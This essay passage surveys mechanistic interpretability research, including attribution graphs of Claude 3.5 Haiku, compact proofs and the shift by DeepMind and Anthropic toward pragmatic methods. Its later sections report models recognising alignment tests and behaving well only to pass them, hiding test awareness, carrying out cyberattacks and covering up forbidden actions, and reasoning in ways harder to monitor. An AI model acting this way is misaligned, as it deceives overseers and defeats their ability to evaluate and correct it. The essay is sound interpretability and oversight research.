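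At the algorithmic level, looking up an entry in a table is a different operation from adding angles. Damage to one entry should affect only the sums that use it, while damage to the mechanism that adds angles should affect sums of every kind. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 over a range of about five numbers, as if the model had lost the last digit but kept the approximate size. Both accounts predict this result. Suppressing the same feature on 37 + 58 wouldn't distinguish them either, because the feature is already inactive there. Telling them apart would require changing the model's weights until it added 6 and 9 incorrectly, then checking which other sums also went wrong.

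*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends making this sort of comparison routinely. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a quantity to estimate from a model's activity, name the rival hypotheses in advance, and report how uncertain the choice between them is. Interventions support the graphs for addition, but they were not designed to decide between a table and a dial.

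### Can a faithful account be short?

The account of addition needed thousands of features for a skill that people describe in one word. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that this problem has no solution for models as a whole. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the weights. If such a short description were accurate, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

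Hendrycks and Hiscott add that any short description has to leave something out, and that it will be the unusual cases, where simple rules fail and much of the danger lies. To show how hard the work is, they cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of effort, the researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for one task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule.

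The argument is convincing against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph, though the founders of the field did not promise that. It is much weaker against explaining a single behaviour, because ten thousand sums do follow from one rule. Some parts of models are also more complicated than they need to be, as Draye and colleagues showed when they retrained attention to be sparse. The point about unusual cases has better support. For instance, the 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task did not account for most of the model's errors.

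Williams and colleagues respond to the weather comparison by arguing that a mechanistic explanation need not start from the smallest parts, and that higher-level mechanisms are no less real than lower-level ones. On that view, an explanation in terms of storms and fronts is also mechanistic, and the dispute is over which level to study. This answers the charge of reductionism, but it also implies that a graph of individual features may describe the wrong level.

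Cammarata disputes that a large network has to be obscure. He trained versions of an image classifier over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If language models are like this, people could consult an account of one as they would an encyclopedia, even though it would be too long to memorise. But a list of what each neuron detects would still leave the reader to work out how those features are organised.

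Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that understanding is closely related to compression. Someone who has the equation for a pendulum and its starting position no longer needs a list of all its later positions. But a compressed computer file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand, so they add that an explanation has to compress in a way that helps people understand. They regard it as a conjecture that such compressions exist for the methods that networks learn. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if it is false. AI Frontiers makes a similar point, calling the existence of processes that people can grasp "just that: an assumption". The addition circuit supports the principle, but addition is a skill that people had understood for thousands of years before anyone looked for it in a network.

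### What counts as a circuit?

More basically, "complete diagram" has a clear meaning only if someone can say where a circuit begins and ends. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an essay posted on LessWrong in November, starts from "circuit Darwinism", which treats training as natural selection and circuits as the units that survive or die out. The author found that the predictions of circuit Darwinism vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and that the obvious choices don't seem consistent.

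The essay concludes that these apparent details are the real problem, and that the field needs a clearer ontology of computation, meaning an account of what kinds of things exist in a network that computes. It sketches one admittedly incomplete approach, in which parts that training keeps or discards together would belong to the same circuit.

The AND and XOR networks have identical hidden neurons, and training could turn one network into the other by changing two output weights. The result could be described as a new circuit or as the old circuit with new output weights. The diagram is the same under both descriptions, so it can't be used to choose between them. A record of training might be, if it showed that the hidden neurons existed before the network computed either function.

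### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to quantify at least part of this dispute. They tried to prove mathematically that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. Anyone can prove the exact accuracy without understanding the model by running it on every possible input and counting the correct answers, but that proof is enormously long. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to treat many inputs at once and write a shorter proof. The proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees then measure how good the understanding is.

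Researchers trained small transformers, with one attention layer and no MLP layers, to output the largest number in a short sequence. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof that uses this fact can check only the worst cases, in which smaller numbers draw as much attention as possible away from the largest. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³, or about 262,000.

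Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the model guaranteed a higher accuracy. This supports the view that understanding is a form of compression, and it provides a way to test a circuit diagram. If adding the circuit doesn't shorten the proof, the circuit has not captured much of what makes the model work.

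The same experiments give the sceptics some support. When the researchers replaced the weights with simpler approximations to shorten the proofs further, the approximations left small errors with no visible structure. Such errors largely cancel in practice, but without an argument for why they cancel, a proof must allow for the worst case. If four leftover errors can each move a logit by up to 1, the proof must allow for a shift of 4, even if the actual shift is nearly always close to zero. The errors compounded from one part of the model to the next, and the guaranteed accuracy fell well below the actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle. It resembles the worry about edge cases, since a person may understand the main mechanism perfectly and still be unable to rule out that the rest will sometimes overwhelm it.

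Proofs of this kind also demand more than most explanations do. A doctor can understand a disease without being able to prove anything about every patient. The models in the study are also far simpler than GPT-2 small, let alone Haiku. MLP layers make proofs harder because their nonlinear steps are difficult to summarise without checking each neuron on each input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found such a summary for small networks that add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock. The MLP layer approximates an integral of periodic functions, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. A diagram of that layer would show many neurons connected to the same inputs and outputs, but not that together they approximate an integral, which is the fact that made the proof shorter.

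## What are incomplete diagrams good for?

A diagram that leaves out most of a computation can still reveal an unexpected mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs and interventions to look for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its cases of two-step reasoning and rhyming are examples of what a partial diagram can reveal.

### An answer in two steps

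Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" excite features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" excite a group labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas features both contribute to "say Austin".

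Lindsey and colleagues finished labeling and grouping features before they measured the effect of any intervention. They then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with something that wasn't a capital.

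Lindsey and colleagues also ran the swap that Hanna and colleagues later repeated in Gemma-2 2B. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps sometimes had to be applied more strongly when the new features represented a place that wasn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into this circuit.

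Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic, as the researchers acknowledge, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer. By that standard, Haiku's answer of "Sacramento" after they swapped Texas for California is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer. They also found a shortcut that operates alongside the two steps, so the swap shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut normally contributes.

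### A rhyme chosen in advance

In the other case, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one word at a time could write most of the line without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the end, which is what Lindsey and colleagues expected to find.

When they traced back from "rabbit", they instead found important features at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features on the word "it" activate features for its rhyming sound, which activate features for candidate words such as "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then influence the last word of the line.

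To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word when they did it at the line break, but not at any other token. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features excited features for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" made Haiku write a transition suited to "habit".

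They then tried the intervention on a random sample of 25 poems. They injected "rabbit" or "green" and let Haiku write the whole second line, which ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to the new word. One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

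The graph was valuable here because the couplet alone doesn't reveal whether Haiku planned it. It also led the researchers away from their first guess. How often Haiku plans is much less certain. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and say that Haiku may not always plan or that their dictionary may lack the relevant features. The 70% figure doesn't resolve this, because it measures how often an artificial plan takes effect.

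### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate of a quarter is their own judgement and depends on which prompts they chose and how easily they were satisfied, so it can't be compared with a faithfulness score.

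A success rate of one in four matters less when the question is whether a language model can plan ahead, because a researcher can try many prompts and keep the one that works. One well-tested case is enough to prove that the mechanism exists, which is how Lindsey and colleagues present their findings. The low rate is a bigger problem for someone who has to explain why a model gave one harmful answer, because they can't switch to another prompt. Their chance of success may also be below one in four, since error nodes hid most of the computation in the disguised request for a password-searching macro.

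A successful graph can also suggest an experiment that covers far more than one prompt. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues found that the three graphs shared many features. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so comparing only the graphs would have missed half of the shared features.

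The researchers then took paragraphs on many topics, along with their translations, and measured how much the active features overlapped for each pair of languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and higher in Haiku than in a smaller model. This is much broader evidence that Haiku represents ideas in a way that is shared across languages, although it concerns which features are active and not the edges between them.

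Knowing only some of the edges can also be useful in practice. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. An engineer choosing which feature to adjust may therefore need only each feature's outgoing edges, not the whole circuit.

### Language models as readers

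Attribution graphs could be more useful if people didn't have to read them all. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, describes a simple way to automatically group features into supernodes. A language model sorts the features in a graph using their written descriptions. Its groups did as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability.

They also tested the method on two-step questions about capitals, like the one about Dallas. For 97 of 100 prompts, the language model produced a supernode for the intermediate step. This is a good result, and it covers many more prompts than a case study does.

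The test favoured the method, because anyone who knows the question also knows which intermediate step to look for. A group labelled "Texas" shows that the graph contains features about Texas and that the language model grouped them together. Only an intervention, such as the swap with California, can show that the answer depends on them. The method also starts from descriptions of features, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong group.

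The researchers then used the method to annotate 200 graphs for Wikipedia prompts, where there was no known answer. A language model judge picked out the graphs that seemed worth a person's time. If a quarter of the 200 were informative, as in the study of Haiku, about 50 would be worth studying, and a good judge would save people from reading the other 150. To measure how good the judge is, people would also have to read a sample of the graphs it passed over. The researchers call this test a proof of concept.

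### Statistics from network neuroscience

Another way to handle large graphs is to measure their overall shape. Network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a graph of connected regions or cells, has used such measures for two decades. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous position paper, proposes applying them to transformers.

One of these measures is small-worldness. A small-world network has tightly connected neighbourhoods but needs only a few steps to get from any node to any other. In the simplest case, the formula is

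σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random),

where C measures how often a node's neighbours are also connected to each other, and L is the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. The other two values come from random graphs built for comparison. If C is 0.3 in the real graph and 0.1 in the random ones, while L is 2.4 and 2.0, then σ = 3 / 1.2 = 2.5. The clustering is three times what chance would produce, and the paths are only slightly longer.

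Another measure finds "rich clubs", groups of highly connected nodes that are also unusually well connected to one another. The paper suggests looking for them when a model recovers from damage, because the parts that take over might form such a group. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small would be a natural test case.

The choice of random graph matters because edges in a transformer run only from earlier layers to later ones. A comparison with graphs that ignore this order could make an ordinary feature of the architecture look like a discovery. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state what the nodes and edges are, which prompts they used, what random graphs they compared with and what behaviour the measure should predict. It lists eight hypotheses, each with a result that would count against it. For attention heads, for example, a measure of shape would fail if it predicted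 the effects of new interventions no better than a count of components.

The paper reports no experiments on transformers, so these are proposals. Even if they succeed, the measures may reveal little about what a circuit computes. In both tiny networks, for AND and XOR, the second output weight is twice the size of the first, so any measure that ignores signs and depends only on relative strengths gives both networks the same value. Keeping positive and negative edges in separate graphs would distinguish the two, but a reader would still have to work out that one computes XOR. Graph statistics are better suited to comparing many large graphs, such as those of a model before and after further training.

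### Google DeepMind's change of course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now work on problems that matter directly for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that researchers can attempt today and that track their ultimate goal.

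Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model was recognising the tests and behaving well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

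In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda describes how simple the method was. It takes the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that says the model is in a test and one that says it is talking to a real user. Nanda says the long effort at near-complete reverse engineering was useless for this problem. The subtraction doesn't explain how the model recognises a test and only partly solved the problem, but it gave the evaluators information they could not get from the original tests.

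Nanda and colleagues also drew on their own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, they tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. They say it was unclear what a better score meant, since the error would never reach zero and nobody knew how much was acceptable. They learned more from trying to use the features. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

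According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of, but simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This distinction fits the case studies of Haiku well, since the explanation of the rhyme was one that researchers had not thought of.

Some of the team's reasons therefore concern the limits of the method. They still consider near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach, and Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version is "probably dead". Other reasons concern new opportunities, since models are now capable enough for researchers to study behaviour such as recognising that they are being tested, which Nanda says was not possible a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues consider the promise of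 the new approach their strongest argument. They don't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time, and they don't say others should stop working on it.

### Anthropic's turn to near-term work

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). According to the update, the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the preceding year, it had moved towards research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

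Several of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so researchers need to find out why. It may also become harder to catch such behaviour by reading what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

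These reasons would apply even if circuit diagrams were much more complete. Still, the reasons are connected to the diagrams' limits, because a team that needs an answer within months has less use for a method that takes a lot of skilled labour. A success rate of one prompt in four is also least adequate for investigating a particular incident.

Anthropic has developed several methods that describe a model's internal state without drawing a circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these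 cases with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler method that uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. For the question about Dallas, the lens might list "Texas" in a middle layer. This would take far less work than a graph, but it would not show where "Texas" came from or what it affected.

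Interference weights are an obstacle to full decomposition that is unrelated to urgency and would remain even with a perfect set of features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model and measured how much each weight affects the model's output and whether the effect is helpful.

### The case for complete reverse engineering

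The most direct defence of the original goal is the forum post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, whose author worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The post says that reports of the programme's death "have been greatly exaggerated". It argues that researchers are finding simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The small circuit for closing quotation marks supports the claim of progress, though it comes from a model that researchers trained to be easy to understand.

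A reader of the post objected that the goal needs a clearer definition. If it means that one person should understand everything about an AI system, the reader called it unattainable, because the world is very detailed and AI systems absorb much of that detail. This resembles Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from compression. The reader also considered a weaker goal, that a person could answer any specific question about the system given enough time. A very large diagram could meet that standard without fitting in anyone's head, as long as the person could find the relevant part.

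*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. This is a fair reason to keep trying, but people designed only the training procedure, not the mechanisms it produced. The essay says that current approaches may be inadequate but predicts that researchers will find better ones.

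Cammarata thinks better parts already exist. The essay defending neurons as building blocks recommends studying them and their circuits directly, with AI agents running large-scale experiments to test explanations. It reports that neurons look similarly interpretable in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. If that is right, researchers gave up on full decomposition partly because they had chosen the wrong parts.

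Other critics object to the pragmatic approach itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (yogesh, 2026) argues that researchers have to choose between understanding the machine and improving a metric. The Sonnet 4.5 example is a reasonable answer, since the intervention there exposed a misleading metric. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that asking how research will be useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risks of AI without a deep theory of intelligence.
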